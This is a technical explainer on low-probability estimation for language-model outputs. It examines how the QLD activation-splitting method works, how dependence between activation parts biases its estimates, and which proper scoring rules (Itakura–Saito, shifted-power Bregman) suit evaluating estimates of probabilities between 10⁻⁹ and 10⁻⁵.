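A small example with four runs and only two whitened dimensions shows the whole procedure. The remainder b is then a single number, like a. The values below are √5 times the whitened ones, to keep them whole. The target has three competitors. It beats X when a + b > 2.2, Y when a − b/4 > 2.2 and Z when 2a + b < 12. The point nearest the origin that satisfies all three conditions is a = 2.2, b = 0, so d does point along the a-axis.

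| Run | a | b | Lower limit on a from X | Lower limit on a from Y | Upper limit on a from Z | Sampled a values in the interval for this b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 3.2 | 1.95 | 6.5 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.8 | 2.95 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | 5.2 | 1.45 | 7.5 | none |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.45 | 5.5 | 3 |

None of the four runs outputs the target, so direct sampling gives an estimate of zero. Run 1 comes closest, with a + b = 2, just short of the 2.2 needed to beat X. But the a from run 1 is inside the intervals for the remainders from runs 2 and 4. QLD therefore accepts two of the 16 pairs, and its estimate is 2/16 = 0.125.

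With n = 65,536 runs, sorting takes about n log₂ n ≈ 1 million comparisons, and two 16-step binary searches per remainder take another 2 million. The number of steps grows only slightly faster than n, even though the method covers n² pairs.

Finding the intervals takes much more arithmetic. Each remainder has 48,261 inequalities, and each inequality requires multiplying two lists of 512 numbers. This adds up to about 1.6 trillion multiplications and as many additions for each target token. Parulekar and Liu counted 3.3 trillion operations per target on the two-layer model, which took 1.3 seconds. They counted 23 trillion operations for the forward passes of an importance-sampling method that makes the same number of runs. For one target, then, running the model takes most of QLD's computation, as Wu and Hilton say. But 256 targets can share one set of runs, while each needs its own intervals.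 For all 256, finding the intervals takes over 30 times as many operations as the runs.

The shortcut is also why one part has a single dimension. If both parts had many dimensions, there would be no sorted list to search, and the count would take on the order of n² steps. Wu points out that one could nonetheless divide the 512 dimensions in any other way, or into k parts to get nᵏ combinations.

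QLD resembles another engineering method, line sampling, which also examines one line for each remainder. *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026), which applies line sampling to structures in the wind, notes that the two parts of a standard normal vector are independent. Line sampling therefore doesn't have to assume independence, as QLD does. The part along d also has a known distribution, so line sampling can calculate the probability of each interval from the normal curve, as Φ(r) − Φ(ℓ), and average the results without needing a list of sampled values.

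Wu tried something similar in language models by replacing one of the two parts with a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. This can give a positive estimate even when all n² pairs are far from the accepting region. But it performed worse than ordinary QLD, perhaps because the normal distribution fits the tails badly, as Hilton found with the logits.

### How many runs the split saves

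How much QLD gains over direct sampling depends on how evenly the two parts share responsibility for the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model in which a and b are independent standard normal numbers and the target is output when

αa + √(1 − α²) b > c.

The weight α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only a matters, and at α = 1/√2 both parts matter equally. The left-hand side is a standard normal variable for every α, so p = Φ(−c), which is roughly exp(−c²/2), and so c ≈ √(2 ln(1/p)).

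For the same reason, the largest of n standard normal numbers is roughly √(2 ln n). In direct sampling, a run with a very large a usually has an ordinary b. QLD pairs every a with every b, so the largest a meets the largest b, and the highest value of the left-hand side over all pairs is about

(α + √(1 − α²)) √(2 ln n).

The first accepted pair appears when this reaches c. Setting the two equal and squaring gives (α + √(1 − α²))² ln n = ln(1/p), and therefore

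n ≈ p^(−1/(α + √(1 − α²))²).

The table gives the result for four ways of dividing the influence. In the second row, 512 independent coordinates have equal weight and a is one of them.

| Weights of a and b | Exponent of 1/p | Runs for p = 10⁻⁵ | Runs for p = 10⁻⁷ | Runs for p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a matters | 1 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| a is one of 512 equal coordinates | 0.92 | 39,000 | 2.7 million | 190 million |
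| 1 : 2 | 5/9 | 600 | 7,700 | 100,000 |
| 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |

An even split therefore reduces the number of runs to about the square root of the number direct sampling needs, and a 1:2 split still gives most of that saving. But splitting along an arbitrary direction gives hardly any of it. With an even split, *a* accounts for half the variance of the weighted sum, whereas an average direction accounts for 1/512. This is why Wu and Hilton say, informally, that the direction should be 256 times as important as the average one.

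The shortest accepting vector is an important direction, but it can determine too much of the outcome. If the outcome depends on a single competing token, the accepting region has one flat boundary, perpendicular to d. Whether an activation is accepted then depends only on a, so QLD does no better than direct sampling. More generally, every point in the accepting region has a component of at least β along d, so QLD can give a positive estimate only if at least one sampled a reaches β.

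This is a problem in the example of two boundaries at right angles, each four standard deviations away, where p is 10⁻⁹ and β is 5.66. If the activations were normal, only about one in 2,000 sets of 65,536 runs would contain a value of a that large, and QLD would return zero for the rest. Splitting along the line perpendicular to one of the boundaries would work much better. Each part would then have to pass four standard deviations separately, and 76% of sets would give a positive estimate.

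The shortest accepting vector does better when the target has to beat many competitors by moderate amounts. Suppose there are seven boundaries, at right angles to one another and each 1.5 standard deviations away. The target's probability is 6 × 10⁻⁹, almost as low as before, but β is only 3.97. On average, two or three of 65,536 normal draws exceed 3.97, and the rest of the improbability comes from the remainder.

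These examples all assume normal activations. If the component along d has a heavier tail, samples will reach β more often. Wu and Hilton chose their direction after experimenting with several, not from the even-split condition alone. They also tried the target's column of the unembedding matrix, converted to whitened coordinates, and the mean of a standard normal vector conditional on its being in the accepting region.

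### What n² pairs are worth

Kuntz, Crucinio and Johansen (2021), in *Product-form estimators*, give a general theory of recombining samples in this way when a random quantity consists of parts known to be independent. Every recombined sample then has the same distribution as a real one, so the average over all combinations is unbiased. They also prove that no other unbiased estimator that relies only on the parts' independence has a lower variance.

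But the n² pairs are less informative than n² separate runs because they share parts. Each a appears in n pairs, so one unusually large a may add many accepted pairs at once. In the worked example, both accepted pairs used the a from run 1. If that value had been 2 instead of 3, neither pair would have been accepted and the estimate would have been zero. Kuntz and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate still falls only in proportion to 1/n, as in direct sampling, though from a much lower starting point. With n² independent samples, it would fall in proportion to 1/n².

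One of their examples is the probability that two independent standard normal variables both exceed a threshold of 4. This is the case of two boundaries at right angles, split in the favourable way. The table gives the standard error of the estimate as a multiple of the true probability, 10⁻⁹.

| Runs n | Direct sampling with n runs | All n² pairs | n² independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 123 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
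| 655,360 | 39 | 0.31 | 0.048 |
| 6,553,600 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.0048 |

Recombination reduces the error more than 100-fold at every sample size. But when n increases tenfold, the error falls only about threefold, whereas the error of n² independent runs falls tenfold.

The run counts in the earlier table are also somewhat optimistic, because pairs share parts and so accepted pairs tend to come in groups. For an even split at p = 10⁻⁹, 32,000 runs produce one accepted pair on average, but only about a quarter of sets of 32,000 runs produce any. With 65,536 runs, the average is 4.3 accepted pairs and the chance of at least one is about 56%. With 4.3 billion independent runs, the average would be the same, but the chance of at least one would be nearly 99%.

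With 65,536 runs, the smallest positive estimate QLD can give is one pair in n², which is 2⁻³² or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is below the probabilities of the benchmark's rarest targets, whereas the smallest positive estimate from direct sampling with the same runs is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A run that outputs the target counts as only one of QLD's 4.3 billion pairs, so it adds just 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the estimate. The estimate will be much larger than that only if the same a also produces the target with other remainders, or the same remainder does so with other values of a.

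Parulekar and Liu checked how much QLD's estimates vary by repeating each one five times for 264 combinations of target token, model and input distribution. The typical standard deviation between repeats was at most 0.04 in the base-10 logarithm of the estimate, or about 10% of the estimate. The sampling error in the table above is much larger, about as large as p itself with 65,536 runs. The repeats probably varied less because they reused the same stored activations, as the paper's description of the computation required suggests. If so, only the random search for d changed between repeats, and the 10% is weak evidence of how much the estimate would change with 65,536 new inputs.

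## What independence requires and how it fails

QLD's recombined activations have the same distribution as real ones only if the two parts, a and b, are independent. Otherwise p̂ may approach a number other than p, in which case more runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias.

The exact requirement is slightly weaker than independence. For each remainder b, the model outputs the target when a lies in b's interval [ℓ, r]. The true probability p and the probability that QLD estimates, p*, are therefore

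p = average over b of Pr(a is in b's interval, given b)

p* = average over b of Pr(a is in b's interval).

If the whitening and the direction d are fixed in advance, the average value of p̂ is p/n + (1 − 1/n)p*, since n of the n² pairs are real activations. For large n this is practically p*, so QLD's estimate is correct on average only if p* equals p. Dependence between ordinary values of a and b does no harm if none of their combinations comes near the accepting region. But when the remainder b brings the target within reach, a must be large enough just as often as it is in general. For a rare token, a sample contains few or no runs with such a b, so this requirement is hard to check.

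### Zero correlation is not enough

Whitening makes a uncorrelated with every component of b. Wu and Hilton call this only "a first step towards independence", because uncorrelated quantities have no linear relationship but can still depend on each other in other ways.

Zero correlation and independence coincide if the whitened activation u is jointly normal. Its density is then proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), and |u|² = a² + |b|², so the density splits into a factor for a and a factor for b. It isn't enough for each coordinate to be normal individually. For example, if a is standard normal and b equals a or −a depending on a fair coin toss, then b is also standard normal and has zero correlation with a, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value.

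The benchmark's input tokens are independent, but that doesn't make a and b independent either. Suppose that an input has two independent tokens, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the model computes their sum and their difference. The sum and difference are uncorrelated, but they can never both be 2, because the difference is 0 when the tokens are equal and the sum is 0 when they aren't. Recombination would still give this outcome a probability of 1/16.

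QLD does not need independent tokens either. It needs only a sample of activations, so it could run on natural text. Tokens are restricted to being independent because of the importance-sampling methods. One adjusts the token probabilities separately at each position, so its definition requires independent positions. For the other, independence makes it easy to draw new inputs. Natural text might still be harder for QLD, because all the words in a passage share a language and a subject, which could affect both parts of the activation at once.

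### Two kinds of dependence

Dependence can make the estimate too low or too high. Let X and Y be independent standard normal numbers, and let a = s₁X and b = s₂Y, where each of the scales s₁ and s₂ is 3 on 1% of runs and 1 on the rest. The model outputs the target when (a + b)/√2 exceeds a threshold c. (With a single flat boundary like this one, QLD would choose a different direction. The example takes the split as given to show what recombination does.)

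The scales might, for example, be shared or exclusive. In the shared case, they are always equal, so a and b are both drawn from the wide distribution or both from the narrow one. In the exclusive case, they are never both 3 on the same run. In both cases, a and b are uncorrelated because the sign of X is independent of Y.

In the shared case with c = 6, nearly all the probability comes from the 1% of runs with the large scale. The threshold is only two standard deviations away on those runs, so they exceed it 2.3% of the time, and p is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. After recombination, only one pair in 10,000 has two large scales. About 2% of pairs have one, which gives their combination a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24. These pairs exceed the threshold 0.36% of the time. The total estimated probability is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, about a third of the true probability.

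Recombination uses only the separate distributions of a and b, which are the same in both cases, so it gives the same estimate in both.

| Threshold c | Recombined estimate p* | True p, shared case | True p, exclusive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 12 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 15 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ |

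In the exclusive case, the estimate is almost exactly right at c = 6, but it is 1.5 times too high at c = 10 and about 150 times too high at c = 15. At c = 15, the threshold is 6.7 standard deviations away for a pair with one large scale but only 5 for a pair with two. Nearly the whole estimate therefore comes from pairs with two large scales, which never occur in actual runs. This error grows without limit as the event gets rarer. In the shared case, both scales are large in one run in 100 but in only one recombined pair in 10,000, so the estimate is at most about 100 times too low.

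Shared dependence is also easier to detect than exclusive dependence. A natural test is to correlate a² with b², since a shared scale makes both squares large together. With 65,536 runs, the sampling error of this correlation is about 0.004. The correlation is 0.15 in the shared case, so the test would detect it easily. In the exclusive case it is −0.0015, which is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The exclusive case differs from independence only in that it lacks runs where both scales are large, and independent scales would produce only six or seven of those in 65,536.

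### Signs of dependence in QLD's estimates

Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples than the standard 65,536. It improved but levelled off while still worse than the importance-sampling methods. They concluded that the independence assumption limited its performance. An uneven split between a and b adds only sampling error, which should disappear with enough runs.

The reasoning is sound, because if the parts were independent, even a badly chosen direction would eventually give the right answer. But the code that searched for the direction had a bug, which Parulekar and Liu later fixed. Since the dependence between a and b may vary with the direction, the corrected method might level off at a different point. Wu and Hilton also adjusted the estimates for each input distribution with constants fitted to the reference probabilities. This would remove any error common to all the tokens,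 so the remaining error presumably varied from token to token.

Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs show this variation directly. For each pairing of model and input distribution, they averaged the five estimates for each token and compared the average errors across tokens. The standard deviation of these errors ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 powers of ten, or a factor of 4 to 60.

They also found that the corrected QLD systematically overestimates, most severely for the rarest tokens. Their loss figures imply that in most pairings a typical estimate was too high by a factor of roughly a hundred or more. In several others, the loss is so large that at least one estimate must have been far too low. Sampling error cannot explain the general overestimation, because it makes a typical QLD estimate too low and an occasional one very high. Noise in the reference probabilities is also too small to explain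 it, since their relative standard error is about 48% at 10⁻⁹ and smaller for more common tokens.

The direction of the error and its growth with rarity match the exclusive case, which suggests that QLD combines large values of a with remainders that rarely or never accompany them in real activations. Other kinds of dependence could produce the same pattern, though. The example also doesn't reproduce the size of the error. At c = 12, where p is close to that of the benchmark's rarest tokens, the estimate is only five times too high.

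### Heavy tails and fixed lengths

The activations themselves give reasons to expect dependence. In raw form, a few of their coordinates vary orders of magnitude more than the others. Parulekar and Liu confirmed this for the three benchmark models, using activations from just before the final normalisation. Whitening made the variances much more even, including on activations they had not used to compute the transformation. But they point out that equal variances don't show that the coordinates are independent, and that heavy tails can survive whitening.

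Wu also tried covariance propagation, which models the activations at each layer as jointly normal and calculates how their means and covariances change between layers. It performed poorly, especially on input distributions with few possible values, because the activations in this setting are, in Wu's words, "highly non-Gaussian".

Heavy tails alone would not harm QLD, but they rule out joint normality, which would guarantee that uncorrelated parts are independent. A classical theorem of Kac and Bernstein implies that if the component along every direction were independent of the remainder, the whole vector would have to be normal. QLD chooses a new direction for each target token and assumes independence every time. If the activations are not normal, this assumption may hold for some directions but cannot hold for all.

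The final normalisation step creates a more specific dependence. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains that layer normalisation first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each of them, so that they sum to zero. It then rescales the vector to a fixed length, the square root of the number of coordinates (about 22.6 for 512), so the results all lie on a sphere. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) show that the unembedding then stretches and rotates this sphere, so a model's logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. They found that this ellipse can be used to identify which of several models produced a given output.

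Recombination preserves the zero sum almost exactly, because that constraint is linear, but it doesn't preserve the length. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Combining the first coordinate of the second vector with the second coordinate of the first gives (4, 4), which has a length of about 5.7.

The wrong length alone does not change the output, because Wu and Hilton compute the logits from the activation without adding a constant. Shrinking (4, 4) back to length 5 would multiply every logit by the same positive number and leave the same token highest. But a fixed length also makes the parts dependent. When one part takes up more of the length, less is left for the other, as in the exclusive case, so recombination tends to produce too many vectors in which both are large.

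How much this matters depends on how many directions share the length. If whitened activations were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, the probability that (a + b)/√2 exceeds 6, where a and b are two of the coordinates, would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Recombination would overestimate it by about 40%. With 100 dimensions, the estimate would be about 11 times too high, though the event would also be rarer. An even spread over 512 dimensions is therefore far from enough to explain QLD's errors. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions may be lower.

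Parulekar and Liu also found a hint of dependence through a shared scale. Their estimator models the coordinates as independent, and in a test on 12 hex tokens it underestimated the probability of one token by a factor of at least 1,000. Letting the coordinates share a heavy tail removed this error. But one token is little evidence, and the activations were taken before the final normalisation, which would largely cancel a scale shared by all the coordinates, so the result may not carry over to the activations that QLD uses.

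### Activations that no input produces

Even a recombined vector of the right length would almost certainly not be the activation of any real text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the possible prompts are countable, so the activations prompts produce are separate points in a continuous space. Parulekar and Liu regard this gap between continuous activations and discrete inputs as a fundamental limitation of all methods that work in activation space, including QLD and their own.

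Estimating a probability doesn't require an exact match, though. A normal curve approximates the number of heads in 100 coin tosses well, even though it gives some probability to values between 50.2 and 50.4, where the number of heads can't fall. Similarly, QLD can succeed if the right share of the synthetic activations falls in the accepting region, even if none of them is real.

QLD fails if synthetic activations reach a part of the accepting region that real ones never approach. In the example with two tokens, suppose the model outputs the target only when the sum and the difference are both 2. Then p is zero, but QLD would estimate 1/16 no matter how many runs it used. The benchmark cannot show how common such false alarms are, because all its targets appeared at least five times in the reference runs.

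### Independence as a default

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) make the case for assuming independence anyway in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Wu and Hilton cite as the motivation for QLD. Suppose someone has estimates of Pr(A) and Pr(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related. Under the presumption of independence, they estimate the probability of both as Pr(A) × Pr(B) and revise it if they learn of a relationship. Christiano and colleagues say this is almost inevitable for anyone who has to give a best guess, since there is no reason to expect a positive correlation rather than a negative one.

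Their main example comes from number theory. A random integer up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so presuming independence gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs in which x and x + 2 are both prime. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30% in total. One of them is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Presuming independence gives the same N/(ln N)² estimate for pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

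Christiano and colleagues explain that an estimate of this kind is uncertain in two ways. The count may differ from the prediction by chance, or someone may find a relationship that changes the prediction completely. The probabilities in the argument account only for chance. Similarly, a small spread between repeated QLD estimates doesn't indicate whether a and b are independent.

The size of the second kind of error varies greatly. One of their examples is a small logic circuit with three random input bits, whose last step outputs 1 if exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Treating every step as independent gives each intermediate value a 3/8 chance of being 1, and the output a 47% chance (30/64). But the two intermediate values share an input and tend to be equal, so the true chance is 25%.

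Wu gives a far worse case, estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids. Treating the 27 rules for rows, columns and boxes as independent gives an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Counting exactly the ways to fill the nine boxes, and treating only the row and column rules as independent, raises it to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. QLD makes only one independence assumption for each token, so its errors cannot multiply in this way, but the table above shows that even one can make an estimate wrong by two orders of magnitude.

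The presumption therefore justifies using QLD for a first guess when direct sampling returns zero, but it doesn't make the estimate an upper bound or give it a margin of error. It also applies only while nobody knows how the parts are related. Here we know that the parts come from the same text through the same computation, that the normalised activation has a fixed length, and that the estimates are usually too high on the benchmark.

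*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a later paper in the same research programme, explores the further requirement that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. By that standard, anyone who expects QLD to overestimate should lower its estimates. But calculating how much to lower them requires reference probabilities, which are unavailable in the situations QLD is meant for.

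A cruder check needs no reference probabilities. If none of the 65,536 real activations produces the target, p is probably below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so a QLD estimate well above that is evidence of dependence. The check misses overestimates below that bound, such as an estimate of 10⁻⁷ for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁹.

Christiano and colleagues also quote Terence Tao's rule for revising the default. If two events have a known correlation and no others are suspected, treat them as independent given whatever causes the correlation. In the shared case, this would mean sorting the runs by scale, recombining parts only within each group, and weighting each group by its size. The estimate would then be right on average. But the group with the large scale would have only about 655 runs and 430,000 pairs, so its smallest positive contribution would rise from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. One would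 also have to know the scale of each run. The same sorting would work in the exclusive case, but little in the data would suggest trying it.

Even a valid revision can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum of three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1. The default estimate is 0, and a proof that the first number is +1 raises it to 1. But if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Something similar could happen with QLD if a set of activations had both a shared scale and a fixed length. The resulting errors would partly cancel, so correcting only one of them could increase the total error.

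## Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Whether a correction or a new method improves the estimates depends on how we measure their error. The most common measure, the squared error (p̂ − p)² averaged over all the target tokens, is unsuitable when the true probabilities range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. An estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a token with p = 10⁻⁵ is only 10% too high and has a squared error of 10⁻¹². An estimate of 10⁻⁶ for a token with p = 10⁻⁹ is a thousand times too high but has about the same squared error.

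For a given relative error, the squared error is proportional to p². A tenfold mistake therefore counts 100 million times as much at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹, and the average depends almost entirely on the most common targets. Squared error also penalizes estimates of zero only lightly. A method that always returns zero gets the same score as one that always returns exactly twice the true probability.

### Proper scoring rules

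A scoring rule penalizes a probability estimate based on the outcome. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) defines a rule as strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when the estimate equals the true probability.

Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and count rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected absolute error of an estimate p̂ is 0.3(1 − p̂) + 0.7p̂ = 0.3 + 0.4p̂. This is lowest at p̂ = 0, so a forecaster penalized by absolute error does best by ruling out rain. Expected squared error is lowest at p̂ = 0.3, the true probability. Squared error is therefore proper, and its only fault here is that it gives rare tokens almost no weight.

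*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that an unsuitable error measure can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knows the process and reports the true expected value each day. Another always reports 0.05, about a twentieth of the average price. The constant forecast has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and a percentage error about 18 times smaller, while squared error ranks the informed forecaster first.

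The token benchmark compares each estimate with a reference probability, not with a single outcome, so the counterpart of properness concerns someone who is unsure of p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The chance that the next random input produces the target is the mean of the two, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a good loss should make this mean the best estimate to report. Gneiting gives a theorem, due to Savage, that under mild conditions only the Bregman functions do so. Each comes from a convex curve, and the loss is the vertical gap at p between the curve and its tangent at p̂.

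### The Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton use a Bregman function called the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero when p̂ = p and depends only on their ratio, so a tenfold underestimate gets the same penalty at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The table compares it with squared error in log space, (log₁₀ p̂ − log₁₀ p)², which also depends only on the ratio.

| Size of error | Itakura–Saito, estimate too low | Itakura–Saito, estimate too high | Log-space squared error, either direction |
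|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Factor of 100 | 94 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 992 | 5.9 | 9 |

The Itakura–Saito loss is nearly symmetric for small errors, but it penalizes large underestimates far more than large overestimates. For large errors, it grows in proportion to the factor by which an estimate is too low, but only with the logarithm of the factor by which an estimate is too high. A single thousandfold underestimate among 256 tokens adds 3.9 to the average loss, which is more than the average loss would be if every estimate were 100 times too high.

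The Alignment Research Center's blog post about the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, prints the ratio upside down, with the estimate on top. That version would penalise overestimates more heavily, and the best report in the example above would be 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Log-space squared error is easier to interpret, since its square root is a typical error in powers of ten. Wu and Hilton report it as a second measure but note that it isn't a proper scoring rule. In the example, the estimate that minimizes the expected error is 10⁻⁷, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 50 times below the actual chance of seeing the target. Adding up such estimates for many tokens would give a total risk that is far too low.

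Up to a constant factor, the Itakura–Saito loss is the only measure that depends just on the ratio of p̂ to p and also rewards reporting the mean. Gneiting lists all the Bregman functions for positive numbers whose values are at most rescaled when p and p̂ are multiplied by the same constant, and only the Itakura–Saito loss and its multiples keep the same value. Any loss with both properties therefore has to be lopsided in this way.

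### Zero estimates and the fitted transformation

If p̂ is zero, both p/p̂ and log p̂ are infinite, so a single zero estimate makes a method's average loss infinite under either measure. Direct sampling returns zero for most of the targets, and importance sampling does so whenever it finds no triggering input.

Wu and Hilton deal with this by transforming each method's raw estimates before scoring them. They replace an estimate x with

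ax^c + b,

choosing the constants a, b and c to minimise the Itakura–Saito loss against the reference probabilities. The constant a multiplies every estimate by the same factor, c stretches or compresses the estimates on a logarithmic scale, and b replaces zero with a positive number. To avoid overfitting, they leave one token out at a time, fit the constants to the others, and score the transformed estimate for the token they left out.

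If a method returns zero for every token, the transformation turns each zero into b, whatever a and c are. Direct sampling then amounts to guessing the best constant, and Wu and Hilton use an optimal constant to represent it in their results. The mean minimizes the average loss, so the best constant is the average of the reference probabilities. For probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the average loss is about 2.4.

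This is generous to direct sampling, because the constant comes entirely from the other tokens' reference probabilities. But it is also slightly unfair, because a constant ignores hits, and with the same even spread about 6% of the targets would appear in the sample at least once.

Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these reference probabilities in practice. The same objection applies to GLD's fitted constants. Leaving one token out of the fit doesn't resolve it, because the fit still uses the reference probabilities of all the other tokens.

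Like GLD's constants, the transformation also removes any error that all the tokens share. A method whose estimates are all exactly 100 times too high therefore gets a perfect score. It scores better than a method whose estimates vary between three times too high and three times too low, even though the second method's raw estimates are much closer to the truth. This is a fair way to compare how much information the raw estimates contain, but it hides QLD's tendency to overestimate.

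One could instead fit the constants to tokens common enough to sample directly. Parulekar and Liu tuned their own estimator similarly, on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. But this correction would probably be too small for QLD, because QLD overestimates more as tokens get rarer.

### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, scores raw estimates. It builds on a result described in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005): every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of the losses from simple yes-or-no decisions.

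Suppose that a developer withdraws a model if the estimated probability of a failure is above some threshold t. An error in p̂ does no harm if p and p̂ are on the same side of t. If t lies between them, the developer makes the wrong decision. With suitable units for the costs of a false alarm and a missed failure, the expected cost of that mistake is |t − p|. A weight ω(t) specifies how much each threshold matters, and adding up the costs over all the thresholds between p and p̂ gives

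loss = ∫ (t − p) ω(t) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

SPB uses the weight ω(t) = (t + ε)^−α. A larger α puts more weight on low thresholds, which only underestimates cross. When ε is zero, α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* notes that the usual log-loss has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)). For tiny probabilities, this is almost the same as the weight with α = 1.

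The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. It has the same effect as adding ε to both p and p̂ before applying the unshifted loss, so SPB treats an estimate of zero almost like an estimate of ε. Parulekar and Liu use values of ε around 10⁻¹² or below, small enough to change the loss by less than 5% for errors of up to a factor of ten.

The penalty for a zero estimate depends heavily on this choice. With α = 2 and their ε of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, the penalty is about 3,000 for a token with p = 10⁻⁹ and 30 million for one with p = 10⁻⁵. A method that always returned zero would have an average loss of about 3 million on evenly spread targets, compared with 2.4 for the best constant guess. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of methods that often return zero fell steeply as ε grew, but the ranking of the other methods hardly changed.

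For a given relative error, the unshifted loss is proportional to p^(2−α), so it depends on the token's rarity unless α = 2. Parulekar and Liu multiply each token's loss by p^(α−2−γ), which removes this dependence when γ is zero, its normal setting. A positive γ gives rarer tokens more weight. With γ = 1, the same relative error counts ten times as much for a token that is ten times rarer.

They argue that these weights leave the loss proper, because the weights don't depend on p̂ and exact estimates still get the lowest loss. But exact estimates also get the lowest loss under log-space squared error, which they class as improper. Proper and improper losses can be distinguished when p is uncertain, and the weights matter in that case. Gneiting proves that multiplying a loss by a weight that depends on the true value changes the best report to the mean of the possible values after applying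 the same weight to their probabilities. The last column of the table shows the effect in the example where p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, with γ = 0 and a negligible ε.

| α | Cost of a tenfold underestimate | Cost of a tenfold overestimate | Best report when p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 | 10⁻⁵ |
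| 4 | 284 | 0.16 | 10⁻⁵ |

At α = 1.5 the loss is symmetric, and the best estimate to report is the same as for log-space squared error. The best estimate is the mean only at α = 2, where every token has weight 1. The choice of α therefore affects which estimate is best under uncertainty, as well as how heavily errors are penalized.

### Safety audits and false alarms

For neutral comparisons between methods, Parulekar and Liu recommend α = 1.5 and γ = 0. They suggest an α of 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing the safety of a product, and an α of 3 to 6 with a γ of 1 to 2 for an audit of catastrophic risks. One can also choose α by deciding how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate of the same size. Someone who considers a tenfold underestimate five times as bad as a tenfold overestimate should choose an α of about 2, and someone who considers it 100 times as bad should choose 3. The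 comparison must specify the size of the error, because the two penalties become nearly equal for small errors whatever α is.

The argument for using a high α in an audit is that an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate leads only to more checking. But when α is above 2, the penalty for an overestimate is capped. At α = 4 the cap is 1/6, which is also the penalty for an estimate one third too low. A method that gave every output a probability close to 1 would then score better than one that was consistently 40% too low, although its estimates would not help an auditor choose which outputs to investigate. The settings for catastrophic risks therefore make sense only for methods already known to give informative estimates.

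α should be below 1.5 where false alarms are a major concern, for example because each one delays a release or uses up a limited auditing budget. None of Parulekar and Liu's recommended settings is that low. But a low α penalizes estimates of zero too lightly. With α = 1 and ε = 10⁻¹², reporting zero for a token with p = 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 10.5, while overestimating p by a factor of 20 gives a loss of 16. The ranking of QLD and Parulekar and Liu's own estimator reverses between α = 1.5 and α = 2, so the choice of α matters in practice.

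### Noise in the reference probabilities

The reference probabilities in all these losses come from direct sampling with n = 2³² runs, so their relative standard error is about 1/√(np).

| True probability p | Expected hits in 2³² runs | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
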